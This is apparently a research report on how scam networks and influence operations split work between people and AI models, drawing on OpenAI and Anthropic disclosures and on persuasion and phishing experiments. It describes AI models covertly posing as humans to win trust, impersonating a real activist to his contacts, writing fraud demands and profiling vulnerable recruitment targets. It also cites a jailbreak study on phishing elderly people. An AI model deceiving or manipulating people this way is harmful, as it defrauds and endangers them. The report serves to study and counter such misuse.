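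The "mentor" who took over used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to complete a series of tasks. These included putting down a deposit for a hotel, paying to help a "chosen girl" win a contest, and getting a "VIP card". Each task cost more than the last, and he paid by bank transfer or digital wallet.

The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". They estimated how much money to seek from each man and used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing these estimates, each man's status and the staff assigned to him. They collected the money by inventing charges such as "verification deposits". When a man had sent as much as he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

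OpenAI reproduces one of these demands, a letter asking a man for Rp 20,500,000 to correct a fictitious data error. The letter promised him a "35% bonus" of Rp 39,860,000, nearly twice the payment. OpenAI converts the demand to $12,000, which looks about ten times too high. Bank Indonesia's *Performance of Rupiah Stability Indicators (13th February 2026)* (2026) gives a closing rate of Rp 16,810 to the dollar on 12 February 2026, which makes the demand about $1,220. The letter may be some months older, but OpenAI's figure would be right only if the rupiah had been worth about ten times as much then.

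The lower figure also fits the rest of the case better. OpenAI thinks the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest income of thousands of dollars a day. If 200 men a month each paid one fee of $1,220, the network would take in about $8,000 a day, compared with $80,000 a day if each fee were $12,000. This is only a consistency check, because nobody outside the network knows how many men paid a final fee or how large the other fees were.

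### Where people take over

Conversations changed hands in four main ways across the two operations:

| Handoff | What triggers it | What the target notices |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps: Claude to gig worker | The worker taps a suggestion before Claude's reply goes out | Probably nothing |
| Date Bait: chatbot to Telegram | The target chooses from the menu and follows the link | A new app, but the same receptionist |
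| Date Bait: automated reply to operator on Telegram | Unknown | Probably nothing |
| Date Bait: receptionist to mentor | The target has come to trust the receptionist | A new character |

In "Date Bait", human operators became more involved as the sums grew. A model could handle a stranger who had just clicked on an advert, but a man close to paying $1,220 was assigned an operator. On the apps, control of a chat could pass between the worker and the model from one message to the next, regardless of how much the user was worth. The studio needed people mainly when users wanted evidence that a real person was there. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether a gig worker ever took over a chat that a Claude persona had begun, or whether the persona stalled the user until they came across a real person elsewhere in the feed.

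The most natural explanation is how each operation earned money. If a persona said something strange and a user left, the studio lost some future coin purchases, but it had thousands of other conversations running. The scammers in "Date Bait" had paid for the advert and spent operators' time on each man, and the largest payment came at the end. They needed someone who could judge how much money a man had left and what would make him pay it. Compound insiders gave much the same reason for keeping models away from the sinker.

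Technical skill may also have mattered. The studio could build more than 20 apps and a system that kept thousands of personas running, while the "Date Bait" staff were asking ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's API and how to update their website. They might have automated more if they had known how. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, and both could easily be true.

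As in the compounds, the people involved did not necessarily write the messages. A man could have gone from the "Klub Romantis" advert to the final demand without reading a single sentence that a person had written, even though several people had dealt with him.

### Is this how most scams now work?

These cases show when each degree of automation became feasible, but not that scammers in general moved from one to the next, because different groups with different businesses were behind them. The romance-baiting network that OpenAI reported in early 2025 used ChatGPT mainly for translation. The Telegram bot then supplied whole replies on request, "Date Bait" put a chatbot at the front, and the dating apps let Claude run most personas alone.

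However, "Date Bait" mostly matches the pattern OpenAI noted in October 2025 of scammers adding AI to their existing methods. Its departments were called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team", and ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, much as it did in the compounds. OpenAI described the network's mix of manual prompting and an automated chatbot as unusual.

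The dating apps are an exception, since the studio designed the product around personas that ran by themselves. One selected case is weak evidence of what is typical. Such networks may be more common than it suggests, because neither company would see one that ran on an open-weight model.

Little evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In its 2025 public report on romance scams, Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, found little use of generative AI. It says its internal monitoring has since found scammers increasingly using AI-generated text and media, and moving from stolen photographs and celebrity impersonation to detailed invented personas. This suggests that scammers are using more AI-made content, but a person could still be typing the messages.

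The current best guess is that unattended conversation will spread first where payments are small and an app or website collects them automatically. Paid chat fits this well, and the early stages of task scams might too. Operators of investment scams that depend on a few very large transfers have much more to lose from a model's mistake, so they will probably take longer to remove people from conversations about payment.

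## How do influence operations use people and AI together?

In the influence operations that AI companies have published, people still choose the targets and the political line. They usually also supply the accounts, news outlets or personal relationships that carry the message. Models mostly write, translate and build software. People keep these roles even though influence operations might seem easier to automate than scams. An influence operation doesn't ask its targets for money, so it doesn't need a closer, and one bad message can't lose it a final payment.

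How operators divide work between people and AI depends on whether they are broadcasting to the public through many personas or talking privately with people they have chosen. Most published cases involve broadcasting, and most of those reached few real people. Private conversations don't need a public audience, so outsiders find it much harder to judge whether they worked.

### Broadcasting through many personas

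A Kenyan case that Anthropic published in September 2026 is close to the simplest form of broadcasting. One person decided the message and gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags. Claude turned these into batches of exactly 50 posts that read like spontaneous remarks from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

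LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes turning one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. The agency seems to have taken whichever side a client paid for, so people had to choose the slant, but they could leave nearly everything else to software.

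Larger networks also need tools to manage their accounts. In early 2025, Anthropic described a commercial influence service with over 100 accounts. In 2026, it described a platform aimed at Malaysia that had about 1,000 accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records and to tailor messages about race, religion and royalty to each of the country's 222 constituencies. Claude also helped them build the software that ran the fake accounts, including a dashboard where a person could set how many artificial views a politician should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

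Artificial views don't persuade anyone directly, and producing them requires no text. A customer who buys them may mainly want to look popular or to report a large number to a superior. In this case, the code the model wrote probably mattered at least as much as its prose.

One person in rural Bangladesh automated more of the work than any of these. A custom program requested fixed batches of text from Claude, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, all supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", set the party line and asked for a tone that was "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers. After that, the operator's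 main job was to keep the system supplied with Claude accounts, and they used 29.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The operation with by far the most staff made little use of ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of it because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party and against foreign opponents. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Together the teams ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and posted on more than 300 foreign platforms.

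These teams reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but preferred models they could run locally, such as the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it fits with what happened in October 2025, when the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report that described much the same campaign as already under way.

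The more than 100 tactics listed in the reports help to explain why an organisation with capable models still needed hundreds of people. A model can draft a complaint or an insult, but someone has to decide whom to frighten and, in some cases, act in person. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs online as if local people had put the posters up. Others provoked a dissident into arguing on X and, according to the user, filed thousands of complaints about his replies.

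### Why most broadcasts found few readers

Most of the content in Anthropic's nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. Anthropic disrupted several of the operations early, so some might have done better with more time. State media distributed the material that reached the most real people.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, reportedly created and funded. The operator also had Claude score the staff's articles, partly on their politics, and recommend whom to dismiss. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, and local news outlets carried it as well. Anthropic placed this operation higher on the Breakout Scale than any of the broadcasting cases described above:

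| Operation | What people decided | What Claude did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Topics, talking points, hashtags | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | One |
| LKM Company | Audiences and political slants | Wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Malaysia | Whom to promote or attack, how many fake views to add | Built targeting and account software, rewrote news | Two |
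| Bangladesh | Party line and tone | Wrote headlines, stories and image descriptions | Three |
| Central African Republic | Talking points, which staff to keep | Wrote scripts, scored staff | Four |

This is probably because a radio station already has listeners and social media companies can't suspend it, while a new persona starts with no followers and a platform can delete it within days. But state media did not guarantee a large audience. Users of four other accounts had Claude edit copy for Russian outlets including Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Anthropic found published matches ranging from text that aired to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

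The categories measure how far material spreads, not how many people see it. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond those accounts.

Operators without their own broadcaster can try to reach a news outlet's audience by placing articles there. OpenAI's "No Bell" case concerned a user, probably in Russia, who wrote about African politics. The operation's largest Facebook page described by OpenAI had about 3,000 followers. The operation did better with articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", apparently an invented scholar. OpenAI found 53 articles online under that name. Another operation got articles defending an alleged cult leader onto Argentinian news sites, while its Facebook posts typically got single-digit engagement. OpenAI put both operations at the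 low end of Category Four. Such a persona presumably has to convince an editor before the outlet's readers see the article.

The batch of posts mentioned earlier is the best evidence for OpenAI's view that an account's popularity matters more than whether AI wrote its posts. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven English tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers.

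OpenAI's view seems right, but six tweets are too few to prove much. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet about 2,600 times as many views, so something besides follower numbers probably helped, such as X's recommendations or the wording. The comparison shows that AI text can reach a large audience through a popular account. Because AI wrote all six tweets, we can't tell from them whether a human writer would have done better or worse.

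Figures from the Chinese operation fit the same pattern. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within the first few days. None of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

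Automating the distribution as well doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a security company's report, describes an October 2026 wave of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. More than 1,000 fake accounts pushed posts by about 50 personas into busy conversations on X, making an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. Individual posts still drew little authentic engagement, and by the next day only about 38,000 of the quote-posts were still visible on the original posts, as X suspended accounts. (The cloned news articles behind the campaign may last longer, since Google has indexed them and chatbots could cite them.)

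Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and was then investigating influence operations for OpenAI, had already told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way.

### What AI did for one propaganda site

AI may still help propagandists even when there is evidence that their reach is poor. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, measured its effect on DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence network. Until September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Because the change was abrupt, the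 researchers could compare the site before and after it, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Publication had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

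The operators also covered a wider range of subjects, but one of the measures of this is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes many topics evenly scores high. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the paper describes as almost a doubling. But this average measures how mixed the typical article is, not how varied the whole site is. A newspaper whose articles each covered a single, different subject would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. Before they used AI, the operators had to copy from sites that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they could take a mainstream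 or Russian-language article and have the model add the slant.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine and analysed answers from 880 of them. Ten articles came from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also not significant (p = 0.513).

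The older articles were mostly human writing that the operators had stolen, which suggests that the model's rewriting worked about as well as partisan journalism. The survey also showed the articles to people who had agreed to read them, so it measured only the effect of propaganda on people who read it. Most of the operations above seldom got people to read their material.

Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated DC Weekly's false claim that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe stories like this as carefully crafted, and think the site constantly published other articles mainly to look like a real news outlet. If so, AI helped most with these other articles, which hardly anyone needed to read. The operators don't seem to have checked them closely, since a few went online with the model's notes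 about their intended slant still attached.

### Private conversation with chosen people

An operator doesn't need an audience to influence, recruit or frighten one person. Anthropic describes an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. An operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, and told it in Persian that it was now the activist. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

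The contacts already trusted the man, so by impersonating him the operation could skip most of the work a romance scammer does to find strangers and win their trust over several weeks. Their trust also made the deception unusually dangerous. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and separately sorted people there by city, job, politics and arrest history. The impersonation accounts once sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

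People supervised the wider operation closely. A committee approved content, and reviewers passed corrections up to managers. But the group's shared AI agent kept long-term memory files with approved sources and banned words, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the live chat replies before they went out. If nobody did, those chats were closer to full automation than to a hybrid operation.

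The operator was much more involved in a Chinese attempt to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, had collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these messages into profiles in Chinese that noted money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could put under pressure.

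Over several days of contact, Claude wrote the approaches to targets in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they came in. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the dialect and military vocabulary in the operator's messages and assessed the target's likely reaction. The operator offered some targets payment for information. Claude then formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handoff to a case officer, an intelligence official who manages informants. Anthropic doesn't report whether any target agreed. It believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

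This closely resembles the work in a scam compound. In both, a person who doesn't speak the target's language wins trust with a model's help, then passes a promising contact to someone more senior. The main difference is that the operator got live advice on tactics as well as wording, so the model helped with some of the judgement that compounds leave to experienced staff. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale.

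In a case OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", users probably based in China posed as staff of a consulting firm and wrote emails offering paid work to US state officials and policy analysts, using ChatGPT to personalise the emails and add flattery. The users wanted to move recipients to a video call, and one asked how to install software for swapping faces live. This suggests that the operators, like the scammers, expected to need a person on camera after the first emails. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no sign that anyone replied.

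Influence operations can also reach the public by contacting institutions privately under false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark". According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, its operators impersonated government officials, tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted invented stories in legitimate media. When a school or an editor believed the persona, the message gained the credibility of a real institution. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to prepare reports for their superiors.

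An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two real people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. It is safer to conclude that the operation made the attempt but may not have succeeded.

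The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to one-to-one contact. Anthropic put the MEK operation in Category Two because its material stayed within the group's own outlets and accounts, and gave the Syrian recruitment attempt no category. The scale is no better suited to harassment. OpenAI saw little public engagement with many of the Chinese operators' posts, but the user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely.

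### Could AI swarms remove the need for people?

The most prominent warning that AI will overcome these limits is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

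Schroeder and colleagues start with Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose human staff tried to influence the 2016 US election. The agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Its posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. But on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't consider this a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think human operators were too slow and expensive to learn what worked, and that AI agents would not be.

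Schroeder and colleagues argue that thousands of apparently independent personas could create a false consensus, because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to believe. This argument doesn't depend on producing more text. Agents could also map a community, join it, test many versions of a message and stay for years. In principle, this answers the objection about distribution, because the swarm would build its own audience over time instead of relying on an existing one. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and expect them to depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

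Sceptics reply that the supply of false content was never the main constraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different work from Wack and colleagues' similarly titled paper, reviews the argument that AI can add only so much because distribution is a bottleneck and demand for misinformation is already saturated. But it also points out that campaigns can get round the bottlenecks by hiring influencers, paying content farms, or messaging people directly on encrypted apps. Most of these routes involve paying people. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) makes a similar point about "cyborg propaganda", in which AI writes the posts and real people publish them from their own accounts. Recruiting those people remains expensive even though the writing costs almost nothing.

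The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view of what has happened, but it is less informative about what could happen. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a follow-up on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect hybrid operations to come first. One reason is that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and even grammatical text can get the local politics wrong, so operators need people who know the place. This weakness doesn't simply protect speakers of those languages, because it also makes automated moderation less reliable.

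They set out four levels of AI use:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators |
| Coordinated personas | Supports many distinct identities that people still largely direct |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks |

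The Kenyan posts belong on the lowest level, and the Malaysian accounts are probably on the next one up. The MEK's shared agent had some features of an adaptive campaign, such as lasting memory and unsupervised sessions. But Anthropic doesn't describe the agent changing its strategy in response to results, and a committee still approved content.

Some reports suggest that other operations have gone further. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com item on a New York Times investigation, reports that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These reports are compatible with the African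 study, because agents can run fake accounts without adapting to their audience or attracting one. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) likewise accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

Exposed cases are also a skewed sample, because a network that posts 50 near-identical opinions is easy to find, while a few hundred personas that build up slowly and run on an open-weight model might never appear in an AI company's report. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often broadcasting fails, though it's hard to say by how much. The swarm argument would look much stronger if researchers found personas that had started with no followers, lasted for many months and built a real audience without paid influencers or friendly media. None of the operations described here did that.

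## Is AI better than people at winning trust, and what do people add?

A model posing as a person in a text conversation with a stranger now seems to win trust at least as well as most people do. What a person adds to a model is much less clear, because most experiments compare people with models, while hybrid operations use both together.

### A week of messages with a person and a model

Alongside their interviews, Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a romance-baiting scam. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each volunteer would message two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was actually a language model, with software that let it remember earlier days, reply with realistic timing and keep a steady persona. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims'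 chats, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scam's fake investment platform.

The 22 people who finished then rated both partners on three standard questionnaires. One covers emotional trust and reliableness, another covers trust in online settings, and another covers how connected people feel during a conversation. The model scored higher on every measure. The difference was statistically significant for emotional trust (p = 0.004), felt connection (p = 0.020) and the overall average (p = 0.007), but not for reliableness (p = 0.076) or online trust (p = 0.085). (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were really no difference between the partners.)

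The gap was bigger for the app request. 46% of participants (about 10 people) complied with the model and 18% (about 4) with the person. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but their main text reports no test of it. Every participant dealt with both partners, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact McNemar test, which counts only people who complied with one partner and not the other, would give p = 0.18 if nobody installed both. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human partner's app had also installed the model's.

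Participants also sent far more messages to the model than to the person. Gressel and colleagues put the model's share at 70% to 80%, which would be 2.3 to 4 times as many as the person received, but they describe it as nearly twice as many.

### How far to trust the result

The trust scores are better evidence than the app installations. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, which a group of mostly graduates may have found more useful. This could explain some or all of the gap in installations, but not the model's higher ratings for emotional trust.

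The sample is a problem for both. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, citing lack of time or interest. Anyone who found the chats dull had a reason to leave, so those who stayed probably liked them more than an average stranger would. The researchers also asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real targets can ignore a message, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could keep someone's attention in the first few days.

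The human partners were university employees who chatted as part of their jobs, after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues think experienced scammers would have done better. That seems right for a skilled scammer with enough time, but many workers in scam compounds write to dozens of people at once, at the end of a long shift and under threat of violence. They could easily do worse than a university employee with only one conversation to maintain.

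Some of the model's lead may also have come from its availability. Its software restarted conversations that had gone quiet, and one participant praised it as a very good listener who was interested in everything they said. A person with other work to do would struggle to match this. Availability would also help in a real scam, but it is a separate advantage from knowing what to say, and scam compounds can already provide some of it by working in shifts.

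When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may instead have noticed clues all week but had no reason to act on them until somebody mentioned AI. Either way, they trusted a partner that most of them could later identify as an AI.

### Why a model can feel closer than a person

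A larger experiment found a similar effect, but only in some conversations. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students took turns answering a series of questions with an unseen partner. The partner's replies came from either a real student or Google's PaLM 2 model, which had generated six student characters. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, so no partner could react to what a participant wrote.

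Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-point scale. After personal questions, those who had unknowingly received the model's replies felt closer to their partner than those who had received a real student's (4.48 against 3.85, p = 0.028). After small talk, the real students scored higher, but the difference was not significant. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would score higher than the model, especially on emotional subjects.

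The likely reason is that the model's characters revealed more about themselves, and participants felt closer to partners who did so. But the real students were giving honest answers to a stranger, while the model was inventing its answers and had nothing to be embarrassed about. Scammers also invent their confessions, so a trained operator with a made-up life story might close some of this gap. The result is therefore probably stronger evidence that made-up personal disclosures can build closeness than that models have a skill people lack.

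In the same experiment, among 334 students who answered the personal questions, those who thought their partner was an AI reported less closeness than those who thought it was human (3.72 against 4.17), whether a person or an AI had written the replies. In both this experiment and the WhatsApp one, the researchers told participants that the partner was a person, whereas a scammer has to convince the target of this.

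### Does skill at political persuasion carry over to fraud?

The biggest comparisons of models with people concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they supplied information, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far the participant's opinion moved.

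Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models with increasingly capable people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the shift in agreement relative to a neutral chat about something else.

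| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Model's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and all the skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. This result is stronger than earlier research would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people, but results varied a lot between studies, probably because they depend heavily on the model and the type of conversation.

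The models' lead seems to have come from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

A persona that sends 300 words in under a second does not look like a person, so a scammer who wants the model to pass as human has to give up most of what made it better than the experts. But even at a human pace, the model was as persuasive as coached debating champions and roughly twice as persuasive as random laypeople. Workers in scam compounds are not usually debating champions, so a slowed-down model could still be more persuasive than a typical worker there.

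In other ways, changing someone's mind about a policy is a poor guide to taking their savings. A romance-baiting scam depends more on affection for one particular person than on the number of facts in a message. The target also has to hand over money, and may hear warnings from a bank or relatives. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did involve money, though giving up to £1 to a well-known charity is very different from giving life savings to a stranger. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

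The persuasive effects also faded, which limits political uses more than criminal ones. The models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up a median of ten months later, and their effect on donations disappeared after about four and a half months. A scammer only needs the target to believe them until the money is transferred, and can renew the effect with daily messages until then.

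### Tests of people and models together

None of these experiments tested a human-AI team. People in scam compounds send AI-written text, but Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop their human persuaders from doing so. The best evidence on teams comes from phishing, where an attacker sends an email to get the recipient to click a link, and researchers can count the clicks.

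In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing (phishing tailored to the recipient) on 101 people recruited around universities, divided into four groups. One group got an ordinary phishing email, and another got one written by human experts. For the other two groups, a model researched each recipient online and wrote a personal message. In one of these two groups, a human reviewer could correct the research or the text before the email went out.

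The click rates were 12% for the ordinary email, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the model alone and 56% for the model with a reviewer. With about 25 people per group, 54% and 56% both come to about 14 clicks, so the reviewer may not have led to any extra clicks. Reviewers corrected the research for 8% of the emails and the wording of 48%, but three quarters of the wording changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. They never saw a need to change how an email tried to persuade.

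The model and the experts scored equally, but the comparison was uneven. The experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the model wrote a different one for each person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, made during phishing training for 7,741 staff of a German university. An experienced security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients, researching them and writing a personal email. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 (about 24%) drew a click, compared with 10.0% for the models' personal emails. However, these were fairly small open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines, so the result doesn't show that a person would beat the best current models.

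An earlier study from Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using a set of rules for making phishing credible, and with a combination of the two. Together, the three experiments show how much the value of human help depends on the model:

| Experiment | Ordinary email | Person | Model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
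| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 4% | 24.2% | 10.0% | Not tested |

The rates are not comparable between rows, because the recipients and the warnings they had received were different. Within each row, human help seems to have made a real difference in 2023 and almost none a year later. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, which tested the even older GPT-3, fits this pattern. After a person discarded 2 of the model's 18 articles for not making the intended point, the rest were statistically indistinguishable from real propaganda in persuasiveness. In both cases the person mainly caught mistakes, and better models make fewer of them.

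Newer phishing research has not settled the question. The 2024 experiment appeared in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same click rates. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers. This confirms that such emails are dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a person would have made them more dangerous. A single email is also a very limited test of a human-AI team, because there is no relationship to maintain and nobody to take over when the target hesitates.

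### A real handoff, in debt collection

The only large experiment on a handoff from AI to humans comes from a lawful business. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that phoned borrowers with late payments. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to an AI caller from the second to the fifth day overdue and human callers from the sixth, and others to human callers throughout.

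People were better than AI callers at getting strangers to pay overdue debts. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. After people took over from the AI, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

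However, the AI callers were poor by current standards. The data are from 2021 to 2023, and the callers sorted each answer into one of seven categories, replied from a script and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI debt collectors that did not disclose they were AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when they displayed an emotion that suited the situation. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but were 80% less successful if they began by saying they were AI. Much of the human advantage may therefore have come from borrowers knowing they were talking to a machine.

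### What people still add

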